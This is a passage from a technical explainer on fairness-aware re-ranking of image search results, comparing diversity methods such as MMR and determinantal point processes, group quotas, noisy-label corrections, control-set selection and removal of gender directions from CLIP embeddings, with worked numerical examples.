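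MMR wouldn't produce a balanced page even if the embedding captured only gender. If the first pick is a man, every other man has a similarity of 1 to him and every woman has 0, so at λ = 0.5 the second pick is a woman. After that, every remaining image exactly matches someone on the page. The penalty depends only on the closest match, so it is the same for all of them, whether the page has one man or eight, and MMR goes back to picking by relevance. If women make up 15% of the next most relevant images, a top 10 would have about two women.

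With a realistic embedding the effect is less abrupt, because when eight men are already on the page, a ninth is more likely to closely resemble one of them. MMR could also reduce chance variation in the share of women from page to page by replacing repeated pictures from the same photo shoot. It wouldn't move the average share toward half if the pool were mostly men.

### Choosing the most spread-out set

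Determinant-based selection (DET) scores a whole set of images at once. If each embedding is drawn as an arrow from a common starting point, two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram and three form the edges of a slanted box. The area or volume of this shape is large when the arrows point in very different directions, and close to zero when two of them nearly coincide.

If the rows of a matrix V are the embeddings, the squared volume is det(VVᵀ). For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity s, this equals 1 − s². In the office example, A and B score 0.10, A and C score 0.91, and A and D score 0.36, so DET also adds C, the man outdoors, to A. If D's similarity to A were 0.20, the pair would score 0.96 and DET, too, would add D instead.

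*Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) explains how this works for larger sets. Each new image multiplies the determinant by the squared length of the part of its arrow that the earlier arrows don't cover. An exact copy has no uncovered part, so adding it reduces the determinant to zero.

A determinantal point process (DPP) chooses sets at random, with probability proportional to the determinant. A k-DPP chooses only sets of k images. If the set must contain A and one of the other three images, a k-DPP picks B 7% of the time, C 67% and D 26%. DET instead always searches for the set with the largest determinant.

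In Celis and Keswani's version, DET first keeps the most relevant images, about three times as many as the page needs. It then looks for the set among them whose images differ most from one another. Relevance has no effect after the first step, so for a page of 50, the most relevant image has no advantage over the 150th.

DET can favour balance more than MMR does, because the number of images of each gender can affect the determinant. Suppose half of each embedding (by squared length) represents gender, with the gender parts for women and men at right angles, and the other half is unique to the image. The determinant for a page with w women and m men is then proportional to (1 + w)(1 + m). For a page of ten, this product is 36 for an even split, 20 for one woman and nine men, and 11 for ten men.

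Going from all men to an even split therefore multiplies the determinant by a little over three. Avoiding a near-copy matters more, because adding an image with a similarity of 0.95 to another on the page cuts the determinant to a tenth or less. If the women in the pool look alike in other ways, perhaps because many appear in the same kind of stock photograph, DET may select a tenth man in an unusual setting rather than a woman. In Celis and Keswani's tests, MMR and DET brought pages only part of the way to balance. The researchers attribute this to variety in features such as background and body position.

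### Why both methods pick one image at a time

Finding the most spread-out set exactly is impractical because there are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 50 images from 150. Both methods therefore use a greedy procedure, which adds the best remaining image at each step and never removes one.

Greedy selection suits these methods because variety has diminishing returns. The first outdoor picture adds a lot to a page of office portraits, and the tenth adds little. Mathematicians call a function f with this property submodular. If the set S is contained in a larger set T, and x is an image in neither,

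f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

In MMR, an image's score never rises as the page fills, because its greatest similarity to any image already on the page never falls. In DET, the logarithm of the determinant is submodular, because the uncovered part of an arrow never grows as other arrows join the set.

If a submodular function starts at zero and never decreases when an image is added, greedy selection achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible value. The determinant doesn't meet the second condition when every embedding has length 1, because each new image leaves it unchanged or makes it smaller. Greedy selection is therefore a practical approximation for DET, without that guarantee. Even if the guarantee applied, it would cover only variety, and the most varied set of images could still show only men.

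### Variety and balance are different goals

Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, define the two goals separately. Geometric diversity is the determinant, which depends only on the embeddings. Combinatorial diversity depends only on group labels. It is the Shannon entropy of the group shares,

D = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of group i. With two genders and base-2 logarithms, D is 1 for an even split, 0.88 for three women in ten and 0 for a page of only men.

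A page can score well on one measure and badly on the other. The earlier example of male chief executives in varied settings would have a large determinant but zero entropy. A page of five women and five men in identical studio portraits would have the highest possible entropy and a tiny determinant. Porcaro, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Information Access Systems*, similarly argue that diversity doesn't imply fairness, although encouraging it can lead to fairer results.

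Selecting for variety can even make a set less gender-balanced. Celis and colleagues (2016) collected 200 Google images for "Scientist Male" and 200 for "Scientist Female", and represented each image by counts of small visual patterns. Sets chosen by a k-DPP were significantly less balanced than sets chosen at random. This may be because the pictures of one gender varied more in those patterns, which would make a k-DPP favour them.

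Celis and colleagues (2018) found that k-DPP sampling did improve gender balance in a set of 5,000 census records, about 32% of which were for women. The k-DPP samples of 400 records were closer to an even split than random samples, and their imbalance score of 0.027 corresponds to about 39% women. The records included a gender field, which was probably among the features used to measure variety. The photographs had no such field, so gender could affect the choice only through visual patterns.

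### Adding group counts to DET

A selection method can combine gender balance with variety by requiring a number of images from each group and then favoring varied sets among those that meet the requirement. Celis and colleagues (2016) call their version a P-DPP, where P stands for partition. It gives sets with the wrong counts a probability of zero and chooses among the rest with probability proportional to their determinants. The counts can be equal or can match the groups' shares in the pool.

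In the office example, suppose the page needs one woman and one man. D is the only woman, so the method must pair her with a man. If her similarity to C is 0.25, the determinant for D and C is 0.94, compared with 0.36 for D and A. The most varied pair is then a woman in an office and a man outdoors, which is balanced and has little repetition.

Choosing the most varied women and the most varied men separately wouldn't work as well, since both selections could favour the same offices. In the census test, Celis and colleagues (2018) measured variety by the logarithm of the determinant. It was 489 with no gender requirement, 490 when they chose equal numbers of women and men together, and 410 when they chose the women and the men separately.

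Requiring equal numbers of women and men can reduce variety more when one group is scarce. Both papers tested this on pictures of scientists and painters, using all the pictures of women but only some of those of men. In the most unbalanced collections, men made up 10% of the pictures, or about 44 if there were 400 of women. A balanced set of 40 must then include 20 of those 44, which leaves little room to avoid similar ones. The 2016 paper found a significant loss of variety in these unbalanced collections, while the 2018 paper found a smaller loss that wasn't significant.

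Sampling exactly from a P-DPP also becomes very slow as the number of groups grows, though it is feasible for two. Celis and colleagues (2018) offer a faster approximation that repeatedly chooses a group with places still to fill and draws an image from it, favouring images with long arrows. After each draw, it shortens the remaining arrows by removing the part of each that points in the same direction as the chosen image's arrow, so similar images become less likely to be drawn.

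This procedure always meets the required counts, but its theoretical guarantee about variety is weak. For five women and five men, a particular set could appear up to 14,400 (5! × 5!) times as often as it should and still be within the guarantee, even in the best case. The experiments are better evidence that the approximation works. Unlike plain MMR and DET, all these versions need a gender label for every image in the pool.

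## How do quotas fix the share, and when do they miss?

MMR and DET add women to a page only if the embedding places images of women and men far enough apart. A quota reserves places for each gender. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Split the candidate pool into images labelled "woman" and images labelled "man".
2. Sort each part by relevance to the query.
3. Take the top k/2 images from each part.

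No other evenly split page from that pool has a higher total relevance, because this one already holds the most relevant images with each label. Other targets work the same way. To match a job with 30% women, a page of 50 would take 15 images labeled as women and 35 labeled as men.

A designer could instead remove surplus images of men from the pool before anyone searches. Kong and colleagues advise against this because it can throw away some of the images that fit a query best.

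### Quotas at every cut-off

A page can meet its quota and still put most of the women near the bottom. Suppose the best images of men for a query have relevance scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.84, and the best images of women have 0.89, 0.85, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75. The simple quota picks five of each for a top 10, but when those ten are sorted by relevance, the first four all show men.

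Geyik and colleagues avoid this by applying the quota at every cut-off. Each group's minimum is its target share of the places up to that cut-off, rounded down, which is the same minimum their score uses. Its maximum is that share rounded up. Their simplest re-ranker, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its best remaining image gets the next place. Otherwise the place goes to the best remaining image from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

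With a target of half, the man at 0.95 comes first. The first two places must include one of each gender, so the woman at 0.89 comes second. Either gender could take third place, so it goes to the most relevant remaining image, the man at 0.93. The list continues to alternate.

The rule has to round because half of three places is 1.5, so it must accept either one or two women. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) also explains that the counts have to be cumulative, because if a rule checked each place separately, its rounded limits would be 0 and 1, and a list with only men at the top would pass.

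*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) uses a more lenient test. It rejects a list only if coin flips would rarely produce so few women. With a target of half and a 10% threshold, the list needs at least one woman by place 4, two by place 7 and three by place 9. The method fills each place with the most relevant remaining image unless that would break a minimum.

| Place | Relevance alone | Simple quota | Geyik and colleagues | Zehlike and colleagues |
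|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 | Woman, 0.89 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.92 | Man, 0.92 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.92 |
| 4 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.90 | Woman, 0.85 | Woman, 0.89 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.89 | Woman, 0.89 | Man, 0.92 | Man, 0.90 |
| 6 | Man, 0.88 | Man, 0.88 | Woman, 0.80 | Man, 0.88 |
| 7 | Man, 0.87 | Woman, 0.85 | Man, 0.90 | Woman, 0.85 |
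| 8 | Man, 0.86 | Woman, 0.80 | Woman, 0.78 | Man, 0.87 |
| 9 | Woman, 0.85 | Woman, 0.78 | Man, 0.88 | Woman, 0.80 |
| 10 | Man, 0.84 | Woman, 0.75 | Woman, 0.75 | Man, 0.86 |
| **Women** | **2** | **5** | **5** | **3** |

The last column has women at positions 4, 7 and 9, like the ten-image list used earlier to compare balance scores. That list falls below Geyik and colleagues' minimum at nine of its ten cut-offs but passes Zehlike and colleagues' test at all ten.

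Repeated checks also produce more false alarms than a single check. If a coin flip chose a man or a woman for each position, about 13% of top 10s would break at least one of the three minimums, although each check on its own has a false alarm rate of at most 10%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold for each check in longer lists, about 2% for a top 100. At that threshold, 40 women among 100 images are enough, so the test keeps a group from being shut out but doesn't bring its share to half.

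In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) let the designer set any minimum and maximum for each group at each cut-off. Their method then looks for the most relevant list within those limits. In their example, the most relevant list of six people has three men in its first four places, where the limit is two. They argue that adjusting scores to reward variety, as MMR does, can't correct the page if one group's relevance scores are far above the other's, but a limit still holds in that case.

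However, a maximum for men is weaker than a minimum for women, because it does not guarantee that any women appear. A page of 50 results with at most 25 men could contain 25 images of men and 25 of empty offices.

The best list is harder to find when groups overlap. If each image belongs to only one group, Celis and colleagues' method finds it quickly. If images can have three or more properties, such as gender, skin tone and age, even deciding whether any list meets all the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

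The limits don't have to apply at every place. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) distinguishes a quota at a single cut-off from one that holds at regular intervals, which could match the rows of an image grid. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (2020) applies the quota to every run of k consecutive places. This matters to people who scroll, because five women followed by five men would pass Zehlike and colleagues' test even though the second half of the page would show only men.

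LinkedIn has used such a quota at scale. It chose DetGreedy, which always meets the minimums for up to three groups if there are enough candidates. LinkedIn set the target to the gender mix among the people who matched each recruiter's search, rather than an even split. In a three-week test in 2018, the proportion of searches that met the minimum at every cut-off rose from 33% to 95%.

### Quotas on predicted labels

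Most web images come without gender labels, so an image search engine would have to predict them. Celis and Keswani compared their own method with others, including AUTOLABEL, which applies the simple quota to a ready-made classifier's labels.

Kong and colleagues' post-hoc bias mitigation adds a third group for images without a recognisable gender, such as cartoons or people with covered faces. It pairs the best remaining image of a man with the best remaining image of a woman, then compares the pair's average similarity to the query with the similarity of the best remaining image in the third group. If the pair scores higher, the method adds both images to the page. Otherwise, it adds the image from the third group. It repeats this until the page is full.

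In the ten-place example, the first five pairs average 0.92, 0.89, 0.86, 0.84 and about 0.82. If the pool also contains two pictures of empty offices that score 0.85 and 0.83, the page shows four women, four men and both offices. The less relevant the women's images are, the lower the pairs score and the more places go to images without a recognisable gender, so a perfectly balanced page can show very few people.

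Kong and colleagues predict gender in two ways. One uses a small network trained on labelled images. The other uses CLIP to compare each image with phrases such as "male engineer" and "female engineer", so it needs no labelled images.

AUTOLABEL-RWD also uses predicted labels, but it replaces the fixed quota with a bonus for including both groups. If higher scores mean better matches, the idea is to maximise

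total relevance + √(total relevance of women's images) + √(total relevance of men's images)

For 50 images with a relevance of 1 each, the two square roots add up to 10 for an even split, 8.9 for five women and 45 men, and 7.1 for men only, so the first few women add the most. The difference between an even page and a page of only men equals the relevance of about three images, so a large relevance gap between women's and men's images can easily outweigh it.

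Celis and Keswani's printed formula doesn't do this. In their notation, lower scores mean better matches, and the method picks the image that gives the smallest total. With positive scores, the square roots would therefore favour one-sided pages, because 7.1 is less than 10. But the best matches in their set-up have negative scores, and negative numbers have no real square roots. The code presumably differed from the printed formula, so the results for AUTOLABEL-RWD are weak evidence about bonuses of this kind.

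### When the pool is too small

Suppose a page has 50 places, but the pool has only eight suitable images of women. Women's share can't exceed 8/50, or 16%, unless the page includes images that fit the query badly. A strict half-and-half quota would require 25 images of women, so 17 of them, about a third of the page, would fit badly.

Geyik and colleagues suggest giving the place to the next-best group when one group runs out. The first 16 places would then alternate, and the other 34 would show men. Zehlike and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since the top of the list meets the minimums but the rest may not. A designer could also stop after 16 images, which would keep the page even but make it short.

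Researchers who propose quotas expect shortages of suitable images to be rare. Celis and colleagues assume a plentiful supply and say this is "almost never a problem" in practice, because the available items far outnumber the places. Kong and colleagues also expect few shortages in web search, because image databases are so large. But a quota depends on how many images of the scarcer gender fit the query, and even a huge database may hold few of those. In Google's 2019 results, 35 of 96 occupations had no dark-skinned person of the minority gender in the top 100, so a quota for that group would have failed on those pages.

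Kong and colleagues' own test probably involved such shortages. With human labels, their method reached an exactly even split in the top 100 for all 45 of Kay and colleagues' occupations, because it could select images from the whole collection. Google's top 100 for "CEO" in that collection included only about 11 women, so the other 39 or so needed for an even split must have come from searches for other jobs.

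### When the labels are wrong

A quota guarantees the share of labels, and viewers see the people. Take a pool of 1,000 images, 900 of men and 100 of women, and a classifier that mislabels 30% of each gender. It labels 340 images as women, of which 70 really show women and 270 show men. Women are therefore only 21% of the images labelled as women. They are also 30 of the 660 images labelled as men, or 4.5%. If relevance is unrelated to gender and to the errors, a page with half its images from each part has on average

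(20.6% + 4.5%) / 2 ≈ 13% women.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show women, so a page without a quota would have 10% women. A classifier with a 5% error rate labels 95 women and 45 men as women, so 68% of the images labeled as women show women. Of the 860 images labeled as men, 5 show women, or 0.6%. A page that takes half its images from each group then has about 34% women.

These figures do not appear in any of the papers. They are calculated for a hypothetical pool, and the table applies the same calculation to other pools and error rates.

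| Women in the pool | 30% errors | 12% errors | 5% errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% | 41% | 46% | 49% |
| 10% | 13% | 23% | 34% | 46% |

As in the audits, labelling errors that are equally common for women and men do more harm the more lopsided the pool is. They do no harm in an even pool, but a quota is hardly necessary there. Raising the quota helps only up to a point. If 30% of each gender is mislabelled and 10% of the pool is women, a page made up entirely of images labelled as women would still be only 21% women.

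AUTOLABEL's result on occupations fits this pattern. The classifier was wrong on 30% of those images, and the quota produced an anti-stereotypical share of 36%, compared with 35% for relevance alone. On CelebA, where the classifier was wrong on 5%, Celis and Keswani report exactly 50% on all 37 queries. That is hard to believe, because even in a balanced pool, a page of 50 would include two or three mislabelled images, and they wouldn't cancel out every time. The figure probably describes the predicted labels, although Celis and Keswani state that they used the true ones in the evaluation.

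The calculation also assumes that relevance is unrelated to gender, which is often false. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2020) describes what happens when one group scores higher. Suppose every man in the pool of 1,000 scores above every woman. With 5% errors, 45 men are mislabelled as women, and they take the top 45 places in the part labelled "woman". A page of 50 takes only the top 25 from that part, so it shows no women, although half its labels are "woman". Real scores overlap more than this, but CLIP scores men higher on "engineer", which also tends to reduce the share of women on the page.

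When a classifier makes more errors on one gender than the other, a quota can unbalance a page that would have been balanced without it. Suppose half of a pool of 100 people are women, and the classifier labels ten of the women as men but makes no other errors. The group labelled women then has 40 women, and the group labelled men has 50 men and ten women. A page drawn half from each group would be about 58% women on average, compared with 50% for a page drawn at random from the whole pool. Mehrotra and Celis make the same point with skin tone, where adding a quota based on noisy labels increased the disparity.

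Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how wrong demographic labels affect the re-ranking of lists of people. They took three real datasets with known demographics and deliberately mislabelled people at the error rates of five inference tools. Four of the tools used details from voter records, such as names, and the fifth analysed faces. They then ran DetConstSort, a re-ranker from Geyik and colleagues that can meet its minimums for any number of groups. The errors could leave its rankings much closer to the original unfair list than to the list it produced with correct labels. Some groups that were not disadvantaged before the re-ranking were disadvantaged afterwards.

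Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred labels in fair ranking "unless the inferences are extremely accurate". That is probably a little too strict for gender in image search. A clear photograph is good evidence of presented gender, whereas a name is weak evidence of race, and recent classifiers make far fewer mistakes on clear photographs than the one behind AUTOLABEL. Labels still have to be most accurate when the pool is lopsided, which is when people most want a quota. If women make up 10% of the pool, the error rate has to be near 1% to bring their share of the page within five percentage points of half.

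### Selection that allows for errors

A classifier usually gives a probability along with its label, but the simple quota uses only the label. Mehrotra and Celis use the probabilities to find the most relevant page whose expected number of women is within the quota, give or take a small margin. If image i shows a woman with probability qᵢ, the expected number is the sum of qᵢ over the page's images, so three images with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 count as two women.

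In the pool with 10% women and 5% errors, an image labelled as a woman shows a woman 68% of the time. To get an expected 25 women on a page of 50, the method would take about 37 images with that label and 13 with the other. With 30% errors, no mix of the two labels gives an expected 25. The method could still reach 25 if the classifier were nearly certain about some images, so it needs a probability for each image rather than one error rate for the whole group. Those probabilities should also take relevance into account, or the problem of high-scoring men labelled as women returns.

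Mehrotra and Celis prove that, with a probability of at least

1 − 4p · exp(−δ²n/3),

the selection is at least as relevant as the best page chosen with true labels, and misses the quota by at most p + 2δn images. Here p is the number of groups, n is the number of places, and δ is the margin. The guarantee is useless for a page of search results. With two groups and 50 places, a 95% guarantee requires δ to be about 0.55, and the permitted miss is then 57 images, more than the page holds.

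The miss is typically much smaller if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If the classifier is 90% sure of each of the 50 images, the number of women usually falls within about two of the expected number. In Mehrotra and Celis's experiments, which included image search, the method gave a better trade-off between fairness and relevance than quotas that didn't account for the classifier's errors.

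The probabilities are hard to estimate accurately. The 5%-error classifier's "woman" label is correct 95% of the time in an even pool but only 68% of the time in the lopsided one, so the same confidence score can carry a different chance of being correct for different queries. Kong and colleagues adapted the method to CLIP and found that it left a larger gender gap on occupation searches than their own method did. They attribute this partly to unreliable predictions on images unlike the classifier's training data. They also point out that the method treats each image's gender as independent, although images from the same Google search tend to share a bias.

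### The dispute over hard quotas

The main advantage of a hard quota is that anyone can check whether the page meets it. Geyik and colleagues also like that a quota is easy to explain to recruiters, who can learn the gender mix of the available candidates and then see the same mix at the top of the results.

Celis and Keswani object that a hard quota can reduce relevance too much, as AUTOLABEL did on CelebA. Only men have the tag "mustache" in CelebA, so half the images on a gender-balanced page for that query would be wrong. This is a good reason not to apply one quota to every query, but a quota can still suit "smiling", where the pool has plenty of both genders. Kong and colleagues apply theirs only to queries that don't imply a gender. They also tested a softer version that adds a balanced pair with a chosen probability and otherwise takes the most relevant image, which lets a designer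 give up some balance for relevance.

The other objection is to labelling people at all. Lian and colleagues cite privacy, ethical limits on collecting such data, and the subjectivity of labels based on appearance. Celis and Keswani add that human labelling is impractical for very large collections and that classifiers have their own biases. A two-way quota also has no places for people whom viewers see as neither women nor men. Post-hoc bias mitigation can include them, but only by grouping them with cartoons and covered faces.

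Kong and colleagues reply that several methods for removing gender from embeddings also need gender labels. Celis and Keswani acknowledge that even a method that selects images without labels needs some labels to test whether it worked. But the objection to labelling is much stronger against a quota than against a test, because a quota has to assign a gender to every image it might show, while a test can use volunteers or a small sample of results.

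## Can results be balanced without labelling the images?

A quota needs a gender label for every image it might show. Celis and Keswani avoid the need for labels with a control set, a handful of example images that together show the mix of people the designer wants on the page. Their methods compare each searched image with these examples, so neither people nor software has to label the searched images.

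### Selecting by resemblance to examples

The simpler method, QS-balanced, gives each candidate a separate score for each control image:

score = (1 − α) × distance from the query + α × distance from the control image

Lower scores are better, and α determines how much the control image counts. Celis and Keswani set α to 0.5. The method takes an equal number of the lowest-scoring images for each control image and skips any it has already taken.

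Suppose the control set has one woman and one man, and the page has four places, so each control image fills two.

| Candidate | Distance from query | Distance from control woman | Distance from control man | Score for control woman | Score for control man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Man B | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Man C | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
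| Man D | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Woman E | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Woman F | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Ranking by relevance alone would fill the page with the four men. QS-balanced selects E and F for the control woman and A and B for the control man. The table lists each candidate's gender for the reader, but the method uses only the distances.

But those distances reflect everything in the picture. If man C stood in front of the same plain wall as the control woman, his distance from her might be 0.40 instead of 0.66. His score would then be 0.27, he would take woman F's place, and the page would have three men. Celis and Keswani therefore recommend control images that differ in gender or skin tone but have similar backgrounds and face positions.

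The embeddings come from VGG-16, a neural network trained to classify photographs, and the distances are rescaled so that those from the query and those from the control image are comparable. For occupations, the distance from the query is the average distance from ten of Google's top pictures for that job. This probably reintroduces some of Google's skew. If nine of the ten "engineer" pictures show men, a picture of a woman starts out slightly further from the query.

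### Adding a control set to MMR

MMR-balanced picks one image at a time, like plain MMR, and each time takes the image with the lowest score:

score = (1 − α − β) × distance from the query − β × distance from the nearest image already picked + α × distance from the nearest control image

Celis and Keswani set α and β to 0.33, so the three terms count about equally.

This method is slower because the middle term changes each time an image is added to the page, so the computer has to check the remaining candidates again. For a page of M images, it takes on the order of M times as long as QS-balanced. QS-balanced can compare the whole collection with the control images before anyone searches, because those distances don't depend on the query.

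The control term in MMR-balanced also doesn't depend on which images have already been picked. An image's distance from its nearest control image stays the same whether the page already has no men or ten. Celis and Keswani rely on this fact in a proof in their appendix, although they describe the term as discouraging several picks that match the same control image. In the example above, man A and woman E are each 0.30 from their nearest control image, so the term favours neither. Only the penalty for repetition, which plain MMR already has, can correct the balance as the page fills. The control term may still help indirectly, because it favours pictures that resemble the control portraits and so leaves fewer odd backgrounds for the repetition penalty to reward.

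### Building a control set

Celis and Keswani tried four control sets for occupations. They picked two by hand from Google, with 12 images each. They drew the other two, with 24 images each, at random from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits of parliamentarians from different countries. Those two had equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers of each skin tone. For the celebrity photographs in CelebA, they built four more sets, two of 8 faces and two of 24. Half of the pictures in each set showed men.

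Their main results come from the best of the four sets on each collection, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The overstatement is probably small for gender, since all four occupation sets made the pages more balanced and the four CelebA sets performed similarly. The choice of set mattered more for skin tone, where one of the parliamentary sets did best. Sets of 100 to 200 images brought no statistically significant improvement.

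When the researchers raised the share of women among the control images, the share of women in the results rose, and the same happened with dark-skinned people. The share of dark-skinned women also rose, but it seemed to level off at their share of the collection.

However, a control set split evenly between women and men produced results pages for occupations that averaged 35% women. A designer who wants 50% women could add more women to the control set and try again.

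Control sets also don't transfer well. Those made for occupations performed poorly on CelebA. Celis and Keswani give the example of a visible age gap between people in the control set and people in the collection. If every control image shows someone over 60 and most people in the collection are under 40, the images closest to the control woman may show the oldest-looking people, including men. Rescaling the distances can't fix this, because it doesn't change which images are closest. A search engine that covers everything from stock photographs to film stills would probably need many control sets and a way to choose between them for each query.

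Whoever picks the control images decides what kind of diversity the results page will have. Celis and Keswani want the affected communities to help choose them, and companies to open the images and the selection criteria to public audit. An outside group could also use a browser extension to apply the method, with its own control set, to a search engine it doesn't run. But users see only a fraction of the engine's image collection, so they may not be able to tell whether a control set suits it. The engine's engineers can judge that better, which is why Celis and Keswani want both users and engineers involved.

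The public can inspect a dozen photographs much more easily than the inside of a gender classifier. But people can't tell from the photographs what the results pages will look like, so a community panel would also need labels on a sample of the results.

### Comparing images with an average woman and an average man

Karako and Manggala (2018), in *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*, start from a small labelled sample. They average the embeddings of the images labelled as women to get one reference point, W, and do the same for men to get another, M. They then run MMR with a new definition of similarity. If d is the distance between two points, the similarity of images i and j is

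−|d(i, W) − d(j, W)| − |d(i, M) − d(j, M)|

Two images count as similar if they are about equally far from the average woman (W) and about equally far from the average man (M). Suppose a picture of a man is 12 from W and 10 from M, and a picture of a woman is 10 from W and 12 from M. Their similarity is −4. A picture of a second man in a different room, 12.5 from W and 10.5 from M, has a similarity of −1 to the first man's picture. Under MMR, adding the woman would therefore increase variety more than adding the second man. With ordinary embeddings, the opposite often happens.

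As a side effect, the measure can favour irrelevant images. A photograph of a coffee cup might be at a distance of 16 from both reference points, which gives it a similarity of −10 to the first man. The cup then counts as adding more variety than the woman does, and only the relevance term can keep it out of the top results.

In a case study, Karako and Manggala, who worked at Shopify, used one query image from a collection of 3,249 stock photographs. The ten nearest matches were all relevant and all showed men. When the method used reference points from 291 labelled pictures of men and 458 of women, half of the people in the new top ten were women, and nine of the ten images were relevant. With a tenth of those labels, the results were still evenly split, but only seven images were relevant. This is encouraging for anyone with few labels, but it rests on one query, and the researchers tuned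 the balance between relevance and variety for each version.

### Learning from human judgments

People in image results differ in more ways than gender, and some researchers object to assigning gender at all. Denton, Beutel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to Diversify from Human Judgments* that labels from strangers or software oversimplify people's identities and can themselves be harmful. They propose asking a varied group of people to pick images that represent some part of their identity well and others that represent it badly. A neural network would then learn an embedding that places the images a person feels represented by close together and the others farther away. A determinantal point process would select a set of images spread across that embedding.

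The proposal left open whose feelings should count and how many people have to feel represented. Denton and colleagues also doubted that crowdsourcing platforms could supply a diverse enough group at scale.

In 2024, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, in *Generalized People Diversity*, built an embedding along related lines, with a simpler question for the raters. They started from CoCa, an image-and-text model that represents each picture with 1,408 numbers, and refined it in three steps:

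1. They combined 100 nouns for people, such as "bride" and "doctor", with adjectives for traits such as religion, age, disability and gender expression. The directions in which the phrases' embeddings varied most gave them a smaller space that mainly describes people.
2. They added places to the phrases, as in "bride at the beach", and removed the directions that reflected the background. This left 12 numbers per image.
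3. They showed raters 30,000 sets of three images and asked which person was most different from the other two. They then adjusted the 12 numbers so that distances matched the answers better.

The first two steps removed only part of the unwanted information. They reduced a simple classifier's score at telling apart pairs such as "person indoors" and "person outdoors" from 96% to 80%, where guessing would score 50%. For differences between people, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", the score fell from 97% to 91%.

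Srinivasan and colleagues then select images with a version of MMR that rewards a candidate's average distance from the images on the page, whereas ordinary MMR uses only the distance to the nearest one. Suppose an embedding recorded only gender, with a distance of 1 between a woman and a man and 0 between two people of the same gender. On a page with six men and two women, another woman would have an average distance of 0.75 and another man 0.25. The rule would keep favouring women until the numbers evened out, which ordinary MMR doesn't do.

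Raters judged most of the resulting pages more diverse than the originals. On Celis and Keswani's occupation images, the share of ratings that called the new page more diverse exceeded the share that called it less diverse by 57 percentage points. With the raw CoCa embedding, the "less diverse" share was larger by 31 points, because MMR chose images for visual variety that had nothing to do with people. These ratings measure an overall impression of diversity, not the number of women on the page. The raters came from the same pool of eight people, in Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines, who supplied the training judgments, so some of the success may reflect that group's taste.

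In 100 sets of three images, one person differed from the other two in gender expression and another differed in skin tone. The raters chose the person with the different gender expression in 81 sets and the one with the different skin tone in 11. An embedding trained on such answers will tend to favour variety in gender over variety in skin tone, although nobody decided on that priority.

The broader embedding, which is built from human judgments, avoids one mistake of narrower methods. For the query "bride", a version that varied only skin tone and gender expression promoted pictures with more men. The broader embedding instead promoted a bride in Chinese dress and a bride in a wheelchair.

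### Removing gender from the match

All the methods so far need embeddings that record gender, at least indirectly. Researchers have also tried to remove gender from the embeddings, so that it can't affect how well an image matches a query.

*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* proposed two ways to balance results without labelling the images in 2021. The first samples the training examples while a model is being trained, so that neither gender dominates. The second works on models that are already trained, such as CLIP. It measures the mutual information between gender and each number in the embedding, which is how much knowing that number helps to predict gender. It then drops the numbers that help most.

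Berg and colleagues published an adversarial method in 2022. As Kong and colleagues describe it, the method adds a learned string of input to the start of each query. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict gender or race from the model's output, while the string is trained to make those predictions fail.

Dropping individual numbers works only if those numbers hold most of the information about gender. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* tested this in November 2025 on a successor to the 2021 method. The successor replaces the 100 most gender-related of CLIP's 512 numbers with neutral values. A linear classifier could identify gender in 94.7% of face photographs before the replacement and 94.0% after it. Of the 100 numbers most useful for predicting gender, 37 were also among the 100 most useful for predicting race, so replacing them also damages information about race.

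The November 2025 method removes directions, each of which can combine all 512 numbers. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender and takes the direction u, of length 1, that the classifier relies on. It then subtracts that part from every embedding x:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

A new classifier then tries to predict gender from what remains, and the process repeats. Removing one direction reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 92.9%. Removing five reduced it to 67.7%, and removing ten reduced it to 59.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The retrieval experiments removed five directions, so their embeddings still contained some gender information. Finally, the method adds the same neutral component to every embedding, which keeps the embeddings close to those the model normally produces.

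A March 2026 method by Lian and colleagues finds the gender direction from words alone. A language model rewrites the query "a photo of a doctor" as "a photo of a male doctor", "a photo of a man doctor" and so on, then does the same for women. The method averages the embeddings of each group of phrases and subtracts one average from the other to get the gender direction. Removing this direction from an embedding leaves it at right angles to the difference between the averages, and so equally similar to both. Because "doctor" appears in both sets of phrases, it largely cancels out of the difference and remains after the removal.

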